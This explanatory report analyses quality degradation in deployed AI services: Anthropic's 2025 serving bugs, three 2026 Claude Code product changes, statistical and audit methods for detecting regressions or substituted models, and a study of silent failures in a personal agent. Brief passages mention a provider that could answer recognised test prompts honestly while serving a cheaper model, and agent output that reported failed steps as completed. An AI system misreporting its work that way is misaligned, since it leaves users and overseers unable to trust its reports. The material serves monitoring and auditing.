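To avoid nonsense, Anthropic's software chooses only among the most likely tokens, taking enough for their probabilities to add up to a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999. Finding these tokens takes time because the model is spread across dozens of chips, which have to exchange data to sort the probabilities. Anthropic used a faster, approximate search that should have made mistakes only among the least likely tokens.

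A compiler translates code into instructions for a particular chip. A bug in the TPU compiler made the approximate search return completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), so the search could miss the most likely token. Suppose a model completing "The capital of France is" gives "Paris" a probability of 97%. If the search misses "Paris", the software has to choose among tokens that share the other 3%.

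An earlier workaround had been hiding this bug. Anthropic added it in December 2024, after finding that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token when the randomness setting was zero. It later traced that problem to rounding. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers, so two steps could identify different tokens as the most likely. In a simplified example, one step calculates the highest probability as 0.4121, and the next keeps only tokens with at least that probability. If the second step uses a value rounded to 0.412 for the same token, it discards the most likely token.

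In late August, Anthropic released new code that fixed the rounding, and removed the workaround because it seemed unnecessary. This exposed the faulty search. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution. It has since switched to an exact search, which is slightly less efficient.

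InfoQ quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News, who criticized an apparent lack of unit tests, which are automatic checks of small pieces of code. His criticism is reasonable, because a test could run the approximate and exact searches on the same numbers and compare their top choices without anyone judging the quality of text. But the bug depended on batch size and on the surrounding operations, so the test might have passed in isolation. It would have had to run inside the full serving program, at many batch sizes.

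### Why detection took weeks

Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also made spot checks and deployed the change to a small "canary" group first. Willison (2025), in *17th September 2025*, quotes Anthropic as admitting that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, an agent that writes a faulty line, reads the error message and fixes it still passes a test of the finished program, but the user has waited longer and perhaps paid for more tokens. A benchmark that also counted failed commands would be more likely to show the degradation.

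Anthropic also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. In early August it couldn't easily distinguish the first complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it began to investigate only late in the month, when reports became more frequent and persistent. Its engineers then had limited access to the conversations they needed, because privacy rules restrict when they can read users' exchanges with Claude, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The company has promised better tools for investigating reports that preserve users' privacy.

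The faults overlapped, and each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so no single cause could explain all the complaints. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect reports with recent changes and didn't immediately see the link. Putting complaints and changes on one timeline would have shown the load-balancing change as a possible cause. Because a company that changes its systems often would find many possible causes by timing alone, sorting the complaints by the type of server that had answered could have helped narrow them down.

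### How an average hides a fault

A serious fault barely moves the overall score if it affects few requests. Anthropic has not published the real drop, but suppose a fault cuts the success rate from 95% to 50% on the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, the overall success rate falls by 0.008 × 45 = 0.36 percentage points. If it affects 16%, the rate falls by 7.2 points.

A team that compares the success rate in two periods can estimate how many requests it must score in each:

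n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after the fault began. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the fall. With p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.9464, n is about 59,000. The table also includes a milder fault, in which success on affected requests falls only to 85%.

| Share of scored requests that the fault touches | Fall in average, severe fault | Requests per period | Fall in average, mild fault | Requests per period |
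|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.36 points | 59,000 | 0.08 points | 1,170,000 |
| 16% | 7.2 points | 234 | 1.6 points | 3,300 |
| 100% (affected slice only) | 45 points | 12 | 10 points | 137 |

For the severe fault, making the affected share 20 times smaller makes the required sample about 250 times larger. A typical benchmark run is too small to detect the fault reliably at the smallest share. With 1,000 questions per run, the standard error of the difference is about one point, nearly three times the 0.36-point fall.

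Examining the affected slice separately solves most of this problem. At 0.8% of traffic, about 1,500 requests include a dozen affected ones, and the team has to score only that dozen if its records show which server handled each request. If the team doesn't know which slice to suspect, it has to test many. Testing fifty slices at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms even if nothing were wrong. Dividing the 5% by 50 prevents most of these, but detecting the severe fault then takes about 25 requests per slice instead of 12.

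The formula is approximate, especially for small samples: an exact test needs about 17 requests per group instead of 12. It also assumes that requests are independent, but sticky routing makes them dependent. If the sample contains five requests from each conversation and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the team needs three times as many requests (1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3). Scoring errors also raise the requirement, from 59,000 to about 230,000 if the judge passes 10% of bad answers and fails 10% of good ones.

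The formula also doesn't account for changes in what people ask. A slightly harder mix of questions could easily lower the average by 0.36 points, however large the sample. Repeating the comparison daily at the 5% level would give a false alarm about once every 20 days.

### The same prompts on a good server and a suspect one

Sending the same prompts to a known good version and to the current one removes differences in prompt difficulty from the comparison. *When LLMs get significantly worse*, a paper from Amazon (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), compares the two sets of results question by question. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, don't show which version is better. On each of the other questions, if the versions are equally good, each has a 50% chance of being the one that was right.

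In one of their experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stored some of its intermediate results with fewer bits, and its accuracy on about 25,000 questions fell by 0.79 points. The published figures imply that roughly 1,240 answers went from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided towards decline would occur about twice in 100,000 trials. If the researchers had treated the two runs as independent samples, the fall would have been only 1.8 standard errors, which many teams would dismiss as chance.

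Even when Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model, 1.3% of the scores flipped between right and wrong, and 2.7% flipped when they moved it to a different type of GPU. Accuracy did not fall significantly in either case. An alarm based on the number of changed answers would therefore go off for harmless reasons. Comparing how many answers went from right to wrong with how many went from wrong to right would avoid this.

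The method also revealed an apparent serving bug. A compressed version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. The compressed version did much better in spot checks with different serving software.

Many test questions take compute to run but add no information. Kübler and colleagues ran 12,032 questions ten times each with a little randomness and found that 5,604 of them never changed result. The other questions accounted for 89% of the flips in the experiment with fewer bits. Running only those questions measures overall ability poorly but detects faults more efficiently.

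Anthropic has developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. How clearly these tests reveal a fault depends on how the prompts reach the servers. Suppose 500 fixed prompts a day pass through the load balancer while the severe fault affects 0.8% of requests. About four reach a wrong server, and only about two more than usual fail. If the team instead sends all 500 prompts directly to each group of servers, half of them fail on the bad group. But prompts that bypass the load balancer can't reveal a routing mistake, so the team also needs a record of where normal requests go. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) locates a later series of faults in the product around the model, which neither check covers.

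### Testing whether two servers run the same model

Customers can't choose which server answers them and usually can't inspect what runs on it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a provider that advertises a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but serves the 8-billion one. The customer sees only the output text, so a test has to compare it with text from a trusted source.

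Model Equality Testing (Gao et al., 2024) formalised this comparison. An auditor sends about 25 prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects about ten replies per prompt from each. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, the test counts the positions where both have the same token or character. If both sources run the same model, replies from different sources should match as closely as replies from the same source.

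Suppose two replies from the trusted copy match at 20 of 50 positions on average, two replies from the service match at 22, and a reply from the trusted copy matches a reply from the service at 15. The test statistic is 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12, whereas identical models would give about 0. To check whether chance could produce a 12, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two sources many times and recalculates the statistic each time.

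In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation (storing the model's parameters with fewer bits) or a hidden watermark in the text. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit parameters from 32-bit ones. The audit of commercial Llama endpoints flagged 11 of 31, and each test cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

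On a set of programming tasks, the size of the difference between two endpoints explained only 39% of the variation in their accuracy gaps, so failing the test is weak evidence of a decline. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to "shadow APIs", which offer unofficial access to well-known models, and warns that passing also proves little because the result covers only the sampled prompts.

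Dilution weakens this test too. If a share f of the replies comes from a faulty server, the statistic shrinks to f² of its full size, which is 1/39 at 16% and 1/15,625 at 0.8%. A dishonest provider could exploit this by substituting a cheaper model on only some requests. It could also recognise test prompts and answer those with the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test designed to catch such a provider. The test uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic and needs only one reply to each from the service. The auditor generates many replies to the same prompt with the trusted model and ranks the service's reply among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

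*API-TAIL* (2026) avoids generating those extra replies by calculating how probable each of the service's replies would be under the claimed model. But both methods require a copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as Claude and GPT. For these, the reference has to be the developer's own service or an earlier sample from the same service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares resellers with a trusted endpoint by repeatedly asking both to make simple choices, such as picking a random number. Models pick some numbers more often than others, and those numbers differ from model to model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the same kind of bias to identify a model from single-token answers.

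Cost matters more for continuous monitoring than for a single audit. The hourly test by Chauvin and colleagues sends the letter "x" and compares the average probabilities from 24 requests with those from the previous 24. At GPT-4.1 prices, it costs $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for hourly Model Equality Testing and $332 for hourly runs of 100 algebra questions. It was also the best of the three at detecting small changes the researchers made to open models. But only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the probabilities this test uses.

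For other endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts where a model gives two possible first tokens almost the same probability. With the randomness setting at zero, even a tiny change to the model can stop one of the two tokens from appearing. If the tokens are equally likely to appear, three replies to such a prompt will all be the same 25% of the time without any change, which is too many false alarms. The researchers therefore use five prompts, because the chance of this happening on all five at once is only about 0.1%. They found at least one suitable prompt for 78% of 131 endpoints.

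These cheap tests can reveal that a provider has replaced or altered a model on all its servers, and a team can then run a fuller test of quality. They would probably have missed Claude's routing fault in its early weeks. If a fault affects 0.8% of traffic, a test with five prompts and three replies to each has an 11% chance of sending even one of its 15 requests to a faulty server.

### One open-weight model on several hosts

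Several companies often offer the same open-weight model under the same name. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied such hosts in the last quarter of 2025 using data from AI Ping, a routing service run by their own company. Listed prices varied less between hosts than speed, maximum context length and error handling did. In two examples, choosing the best host for each request cut the cost of Qwen3-32B by 37.8% and raised the average speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90%, compared with using the developers' own services. The researchers caution that their data don't establish that the hosts' answers are equally good.

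Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, checks the tool calls (structured instructions to other software) that the model makes when other companies host it. The check replays a fixed set of conversations on a host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. In the results for Kimi K2 Thinking from 15 November 2025, published in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot's standard service made 1,958 tool calls, its Turbo version made 1,984 and the host Fireworks made 1,703. Every call was in a valid format, so a format check would rate the three as equal, even though Fireworks made 13% fewer calls than the standard service. The counts don't show whether those missing calls were needed, which depends on the application.

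Differences like this can arise even if a host uses exactly the weights that Moonshot released. The host could still mishandle tool calls if its chat template, the pattern that turns a conversation into the text the model receives, is outdated. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an account of debugging Kimi K2's tool calls on the serving program vLLM, advises using copies of the model with updated chat templates.

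## Three product changes that degraded Claude Code in March and April 2026

An AI product can get worse even when neither the model nor the servers that run it have changed. Claude Code is a layer of software around Claude. It gives the model standing instructions, resends the conversation on every turn and carries out the model's edits and commands. In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful and careless. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), published on 23 April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in this layer. The changes also affected the related Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API that other companies' software uses to access the models.

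| Change | Models | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for reasoning effort | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 4 March | 7 April |
| Deletion of earlier reasoning on every turn | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 26 March | 10 April |
| Instruction to keep answers short | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 20 April |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline, as the serving faults of 2025 had. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems.

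### A lower default for reasoning effort

Claude can reason in text before it answers or acts, and an effort setting controls how much it reasons. More reasoning generally gives better results, but it takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's usage limit. When Opus 4.6 came to Claude Code in February, the default was high effort. Some users then found that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks and fewer very long waits, so the company made medium the default.

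The tests had therefore detected the loss, and Anthropic judged it acceptable in exchange for speed. Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how long a failure takes to find and repair. Suppose medium effort cuts a task from six minutes to four and lowers the success rate from 90% to 87%. Over 100 tasks, it saves 200 minutes and adds three failures. The user gains 110 minutes overall if each failure takes half an hour to repair, but loses 160 if each takes two hours. The break-even point is about 67 minutes per failure. A mistake in a quick edit usually takes little time to fix, but in a long unattended run the agent may build much more work on a mistake before anyone sees it.

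Anthropic added a notice at startup and a visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. That is weak evidence that they were satisfied, because people often keep a default without thinking. Anthropic says a dialog in the product explained the change, while Fortune (2026) reports that many users complained the company had not highlighted it. The complaints came from a self-selected group, so they can't be used to estimate how many users were worse off. Anthropic could have learned more by assigning the two defaults at random and comparing how often people interrupted the agent or undid its edits.

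Anthropic reversed the change after users said they preferred better results by default and would choose lower effort for simple tasks. The default effort became "xhigh", a level above high, for Opus 4.7 and high for all other models.

### Reasoning deleted on every turn

A model keeps no state between requests, so Claude Code sends the whole conversation each time, including Claude's earlier reasoning. To avoid reprocessing all of it, the API caches its recent work and reuses it up to the first point where the new request differs. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News that everything except the latest message normally comes from the cache. If a session is idle for an hour, the cache expires and the API must process the full conversation again on the next request. In an extreme case, that is more than 900,000 tokens at once, which uses a significant part of some subscribers'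 limits.

Anthropic first advised users on social media and added a tip to clear old conversations. It then tried removing old tool results, old messages or old reasoning from resumed sessions, and removing reasoning worked best. The version it released on 26 March should have removed old reasoning only once, on the first request after the idle hour, when the cache was lost anyway. Because of a bug, the deletion continued for the rest of the session, and every later request had the API keep only the most recent block of reasoning.

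The conversation still contained Claude's earlier actions, but less and less of the reasoning behind them. Suppose Claude works out that a function must stay as it is because another program depends on it, and writes slightly awkward code to avoid changing it. A few turns later, the code is still in the conversation but the reason for it is gone, so Claude may tidy the code and break the other program. If a user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the software counted it as a new turn and deleted the reasoning from the unfinished turn as well.

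The change passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and Anthropic's staff did not catch the bug when they used the product themselves. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One affected how Anthropic's internal version queued messages, and the other changed how the product displayed reasoning. The second unintentionally suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

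An automatic test for this bug could move the clock forward by 61 minutes, send three messages and check that only the first request includes a deletion instruction. It would not have to judge the quality of any text. But someone would have to think to check the second and third requests, because the first one behaved as intended.

Some users routinely resume old sessions, though Anthropic calls this a corner case. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 idle sessions on his computer and estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones. Several developers on Hacker News described the same habit. These are heavy users, and Anthropic has not published the share of sessions that people resume after an hour. It could have calculated that share from past request times when it decided what to test.

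### Cache misses as indirect evidence

Infrastructure monitoring generally can't distinguish good answers from bad ones, but the deletion bug is a partial exception. According to *Context editing*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, removing old reasoning makes the cache unusable from that point on. Each affected request therefore had to reprocess text that should have come from the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users separately reported that their usage limits were draining faster than expected.

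Suppose it costs $1.50 to read a million tokens from the cache and $18.75 to process and store them again. In a 200,000-token session, reading the whole conversation from the cache costs $0.30 per turn. If a deletion forces the API to reprocess the last 50,000 tokens, the turn costs $1.16, almost four times as much.

In February, a month before the bug, Willison (2026) quoted a Claude Code team member as saying that the team ran alerts on its cache hit rate, the share of input that comes from the cache, and declared an incident when the rate was too low. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't mention whether these alerts went off. If the affected sessions were a small share of traffic, the overall hit rate may have moved too little to trigger them.

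A separate cache hit rate for the second and later requests after a session had been idle for an hour would have been more sensitive. Anthropic's guide to prompt caching in Claude Code lists harmless actions that also cause cache misses, such as switching models, connecting new tools and replacing a long conversation with a summary. These usually cause one slow, expensive turn, after which the cache works again. Misses on turn after turn in the same session would therefore have pointed to a fault.

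The API also provides a more direct signal, the number of turns of reasoning it removed. As documented in late 2026, the response includes this number when a request asks for deletions. In a resumed session, it should be above zero on only one turn. With the bug, it would have been above zero on every turn, so an alert on repeated deletions would have shown engineers which feature to inspect.

Neither signal could have shown whether the answers were worse. Repeatedly deleting old tool results that Claude no longer needed would cause similar cache misses without harming the work. Someone would still have had to compare output from the affected sessions with output from other sessions.

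The other two changes would have been harder to notice this way. Lower effort reduces waiting time and token use, so the infrastructure graphs would have improved. A new system prompt makes the API rebuild its cache, but that happens after every prompt change, good or bad.

### Testing a prompt line by line

Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor. Anthropic says this makes it better at hard problems but uses more tokens. The company added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and Anthropic released the new prompt with the model on 16 April.

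While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran more ablations (tests that remove one line of the prompt at a time to see its effect) and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

With many evaluations, as with many slices of traffic, one may show a drop by chance, but a false drop for both models is less likely. If there were 20 evaluations, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per model, and the two models' results were independent, the chance of at least one evaluation giving a false alarm for both models would be about 5%. The results probably weren't fully independent, since both models did the same tasks. Anthropic has not published the number of evaluations or tasks, but withdrawing one line was such a small change that it didn't need strong evidence.

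Detecting a drop of this size takes a large test. Suppose an agent solves 80% of tasks without the line and 77% with it. A team that tests each prompt on a different sample of tasks needs about 2,900 tasks per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the team runs the same tasks with both prompts, and 6% of tasks go from solved to failed while 3% go the other way, it needs about 780 tasks. Testing 20 lines separately would take 21 runs of those 780 tasks, one for each line and one baseline, or about 16,400 attempts.

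Removing single lines can also miss a problem that two lines both cause. Anthropic says the length limit caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. Suppose a prompt contains two instructions to be brief, and either one alone lowers the success rate from 80% to 77%. Removing one leaves the other in force, so the score stays at 77% and both lines look harmless. Adding each line separately to a prompt that contains neither would reveal the problem. Two lines may also be harmless separately but harmful together, and only a test that starts from the full prompt will find that. A careful team would test in both directions or remove related lines as a group.

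InfoQ reports that a Reddit user still found instructions to be brief in the system prompt after Anthropic withdrew the line. The user quotes the wording "short and concise", which differs from the withdrawn line, so Anthropic may have removed one instruction and left others with a similar effect. The user also wrote a workaround that improved the output, which InfoQ takes as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the workaround addressed five problems at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of brevity.

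### A user's analysis of 234,760 tool calls

Three weeks before the postmortem, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD, filed an issue titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates" on Claude Code's public GitHub page. The issue, which Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quoted, became the best-known evidence for the complaints.

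The data came from the logs of her collaborator Ben Vanik, who had Claude write the analysis and also published it as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from four programming projects between 30 January and 1 April.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
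|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Laurenzo and Vanik concluded that Claude was reasoning less and had therefore stopped studying code before changing it. Where the logs no longer showed Claude's reasoning, they estimated its length from the length of a signature that the API attaches to each block. The two lengths had a correlation of 0.97 where both were available. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February. They also linked the decline to an update that hid Claude's reasoning from the logs and reached all of Vanik's sessions between 5 and 12 March.

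Cherny replied on 6 April that the update changed only what users could see and that Claude was still reasoning as before, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Vanik's figures support him on this, because the estimated median was about 560 characters just before the update and 600 after it. For the earlier fall, Cherny pointed to the medium default and to adaptive thinking, a feature introduced with Opus 4.6 on 9 February that lets the model vary how long it reasons. Laurenzo answered that no combination of effort settings had fixed the behaviour in her team's tests.

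The dates support Laurenzo's account. File reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 in the week after, before any of the three changes in Anthropic's postmortem. Adaptive thinking is a plausible cause, and some separate evidence also suggests that it was. Cherny read five transcripts from another user who had complained on Hacker News. Every request had used high effort, but on the turns where Claude invented details, such as a software version, it had not reasoned at all. Turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off while Anthropic investigated. One user said this made a huge difference, and another still got poor results. Five transcripts that a user chose as bad examples can't establish how common the problem was, but the postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking.

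Vanik's data also have weaknesses. The published percentages imply only about 1,200 edits in the first period, compared with about 15,000 in the third. In early March he also went from running at most three sessions at a time to ten or more, across more projects, which alone could have led to more interruptions. That change came too late to explain the fall in file reads in mid-February.

Two of the more striking numbers in the analysis may be misleading. A script that Vanik wrote to catch Claude stopping early or avoiding responsibility intervened 173 times in the 17 days from 8 March and never before. But he wrote it in response to that behaviour, so it may not have been running earlier. The analysis also reports that API requests rose 80-fold from February to March. Its February total of 1,498 requests is probably incomplete, because its other figures imply about 16,000 tool calls by 12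 February.

Even so, file reads per edit is easy to compute without reference answers, and in these logs it fell about two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. It is still a proxy, because an agent that already has the relevant files in its conversation can safely read less. A fall is therefore a reason to examine the edits themselves.

### What Anthropic changed

The postmortem appeared seven weeks after the first change, as a consultant quoted by LeadDev pointed out. By then some users had cancelled their subscriptions, according to Fortune. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits and announced several changes of practice:

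- More of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, with further line-by-line tests.
- Instructions meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Changes that might make Claude less capable will get a longer trial period, more evaluations and a gradual release.

The prompt tests address the third fault directly. Using the public version would probably not have been enough to find the deletion bug, since the display change hid it there too. More evaluations would have measured the loss from the effort setting more precisely, but Anthropic would still have had to decide how much loss to accept for more speed. A gradual release would at least have let it hear from some users before changing the default for everyone.

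Anthropic also improved its automated code reviewer. When it reran the reviewer on the code that had introduced the deletion bug, Opus 4.7 found the bug if it had access to all the relevant repositories, while Opus 4.6 missed it. The test covered only one known bug, and Anthropic didn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises on sound code.

Resuming old sessions still has a cost. As of late 2026, Anthropic's documentation describes a feature, which users can turn off, that can replace a long idle conversation with a summary. A summary can also omit the reason for an earlier decision, so this feature needs the same kind of test on the turns that follow.

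Some users suspected a further cause that the postmortem doesn't cover. InfoQ reports complaints on Reddit that Claude Code hands subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than people expect, and that users can see when this happens only in detailed logs. One commenter warned that a person working with the agent can notice and correct poor work, but in an automated pipeline it may go unnoticed until three tasks later.

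## Silent failures in a live agent system and what a trace should contain

An agent that runs on a schedule, with nobody checking each result, can fail for weeks before anyone notices. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents such failures in one personal assistant, which has run continuously on a single Mac since early March 2026. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, uses language models from eight providers and sends its owner messages through WhatsApp and Discord. By the end of the study it had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks.

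Wu included every incident from 9 April to 2 June 2026 that reached the live system, went unnoticed for a time while all automated indicators looked normal, and later received a full written analysis of its causes. Wu sorted these 22 incidents by how the error escaped notice.

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operating environment behaved unexpectedly | 1, plus 6 smaller events | The messaging app folded messages longer than about 4,000 characters |
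| The code relied on a false assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| The error disappeared or lost its cause on the way to a person | 5 | A digest failed for two days with only "502: Bad Gateway", when the cause was a used-up quota |
| The system turned an error into plausible content | 4 | A digest described a crisis at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that had not happened |
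| Someone skipped a step, or a diagnostic tool failed | 8 | A finished and tested daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The silent periods lasted from hours to 60 days. In the longest, macOS blocked a backup to an external drive. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, and the system recorded their empty output as normal.

Wu considers fabricated content the most dangerous class of failure because the owner receives something that looks healthy. Wu also believes this class is specific to systems built on language models, but in one of the four incidents an ordinary script produced the content. After the model call failed, the script filled a weekly review with leftover headings and recorded the model's step as completed.

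### Who noticed the failures

| What revealed the failure | Share, according to Wu |
|---|---|
| A person read what the assistant had sent | About 70% |
| The fault appeared when the code ran on the production machine | "High" |
| The system's checks on its own output and monitoring | "Rising" |
| Unit tests and pre-release checks | About 0 |

Wu calls these shares qualitative, so the 70% is an estimate rather than a count. The figure for tests is near zero because all 22 incidents are silent failures, and a fault that a test caught never became one. If the tests had stopped 200 other faults before release, they would have caught far more than the 15 or so that a person noticed. The study is good evidence that reading outputs finds failures that thousands of tests miss, but it can't show which method finds more overall.

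Wu also asked whether the checks in place before each of the first 15 incidents could have caught it. None could have caught it fully, again partly because of how the incidents were selected. In 12 of the 15, the reason was that nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. The people who wrote the checks added afterwards judged that they would be at least half effective at blocking a repeat in 13 of the 15.

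For months, 67 of the existing checks ran an empty piece of code and therefore always passed. Wu had begun deliberately breaking the system to confirm that each new check would fail, and discovered the problem only because one check still passed.

The reading became a weekly 30-minute routine in which the owner writes no code and checks only how noisy the alerts are, how late messages arrive, how informative they are and how good the replies are. It kept finding more than the automated tools did. But this assistant has one attentive owner, who sees much of what it sends. Someone at the online shop who spent the same 30 minutes a week, at one conversation a minute, would read 30 conversations. They would have a 79% chance of seeing a fault that affects 5% of conversations, but only a 21% chance of seeing one that affects 0.8%, as Claude's routing fault did at first.

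Wu tried to automate part of the reading with an LLM "observer" that criticises the previous day's messages. It found real regressions, including a fabrication and two bugs in the observer itself. It also had a wrong file path when it went live, and its text sampling led it to falsely report that a message had been cut off. Wu gives no hit or false-alarm rates, so these examples show that such a tool can help, but not how far to trust it.

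The study covers one system over eight weeks, and Wu doesn't expect the frequencies to hold elsewhere. It leaves out failures that were still silent in June, so the longest silent failure may have lasted well over 60 days. Wu and Claude, which helped build the system, classified the incidents without independent raters, and Claude also drafted the paper. The descriptions of how each failure happened are more useful than the percentages because anyone can check them against the public code and incident reports.

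### Tracing an invented crisis to its cause

A nightly job for the Hugging Face digest has a model extract findings from about 290 notes in batches, then makes a final model call to look for patterns across the findings. One night, a note contained half of a two-part character code. This made the program fail while writing its request to the model, so the request broke off in the middle, and the software in front of the model rejected it as malformed (status 400).

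A logging function then printed the error message to the same channel the calling script read for results, so the script saved "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as a finding. The final call asked the model to find patterns. The model found error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a platform in crisis, which the assistant sent to its owner as a routine digest.

If the owner doubts the digest, an engineer with the right records would work backwards from it to the cause in six steps.

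| Recorded field | What she would see |
|---|---|
| The message sent, with an identifier for the run | Which night's run produced the digest |
| The assembled prompt of the final call | Error messages in place of findings |
| The source of each item in that prompt | Saved results from the earlier calls |
| The status and full error text of those calls | Status 400, bad JSON |
| The body of the rejected request | Text that breaks off at a malformed character |
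| The version of the code | The exact logging function that ran |

The assembled prompt, the full text the model received, matters most. Without it, the engineer sees normal instructions, normal notes and a false digest, and would probably conclude that the model had made something up. She might switch models or add an instruction not to invent facts, but the next malformed request could cause the same failure.

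She also needs to see the whole chain of events that led to the failure, not just the first one. Removing the bad character would fix that night's digest, but other errors could still enter the findings. Every recurrence in the study followed a repair that addressed only the event that triggered the failure. The most important change here was a single redirection in the script that sent the logging output to a separate channel.

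These records would have located the fault, but only after someone doubted the digest. The right fields are also easy to choose once the cause is known, and other incidents in the study show what this list would miss.

- In one, the agent wrote notes into a file that the surrounding software treated as a control file. For 13 hours the model answered every message with a code meaning "nothing to report", which the software removed before delivery, so the owner received nothing. A trace should therefore hold the message that the user received as well as the model's output.
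- The "502: Bad Gateway" alert was useless because each of three programs had passed on less of the original error than it received. A trace should keep the first error in full.
- The blocked diagnostic tools returned the same empty result as a successful search that finds nothing. A trace should distinguish the two. If the shop's policy search returns no pages, an engineer needs to know whether none matched or the search failed.
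- The job that nobody had scheduled left no trace at all. Only a comparison between the jobs that should run and the jobs that did run would reveal it.

### The fields of a trace and OpenTelemetry's coverage

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are the main open standard for such records. They give each field an agreed name and meaning so that different tools can read the same trace. The table lists what a trace should hold and one case that shows why. The last column is based on the field list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, which the project moved to a separate repository in June 2026.

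| What to record | Case in which it would help | Standard field |
|---|---|---|
| Input and assembled prompt | The invented crisis | Yes, off by default |
| Model requested and model that answered | A provider redirects a name to another model | Yes |
| Prompt version | Claude Code's limit on answer length | Prompt name only |
| Code version | Claude Code's deletion of earlier reasoning | Agent version |
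| Settings | Claude Code's lower default effort | Randomness, length limit and others, but no effort level |
| Retrieved documents | The shop's out-of-date policy page | Identifier and relevance score, off by default |
| Tool calls | A refund that the assistant promised but never made | Tool name; arguments and result are off by default |
| Model's output | A wrong answer with a success code | Yes, off by default |
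| Message the user received | The 13 hours of empty replies | No |
| Outcome for the user | A customer whose valid refund never arrives | No |

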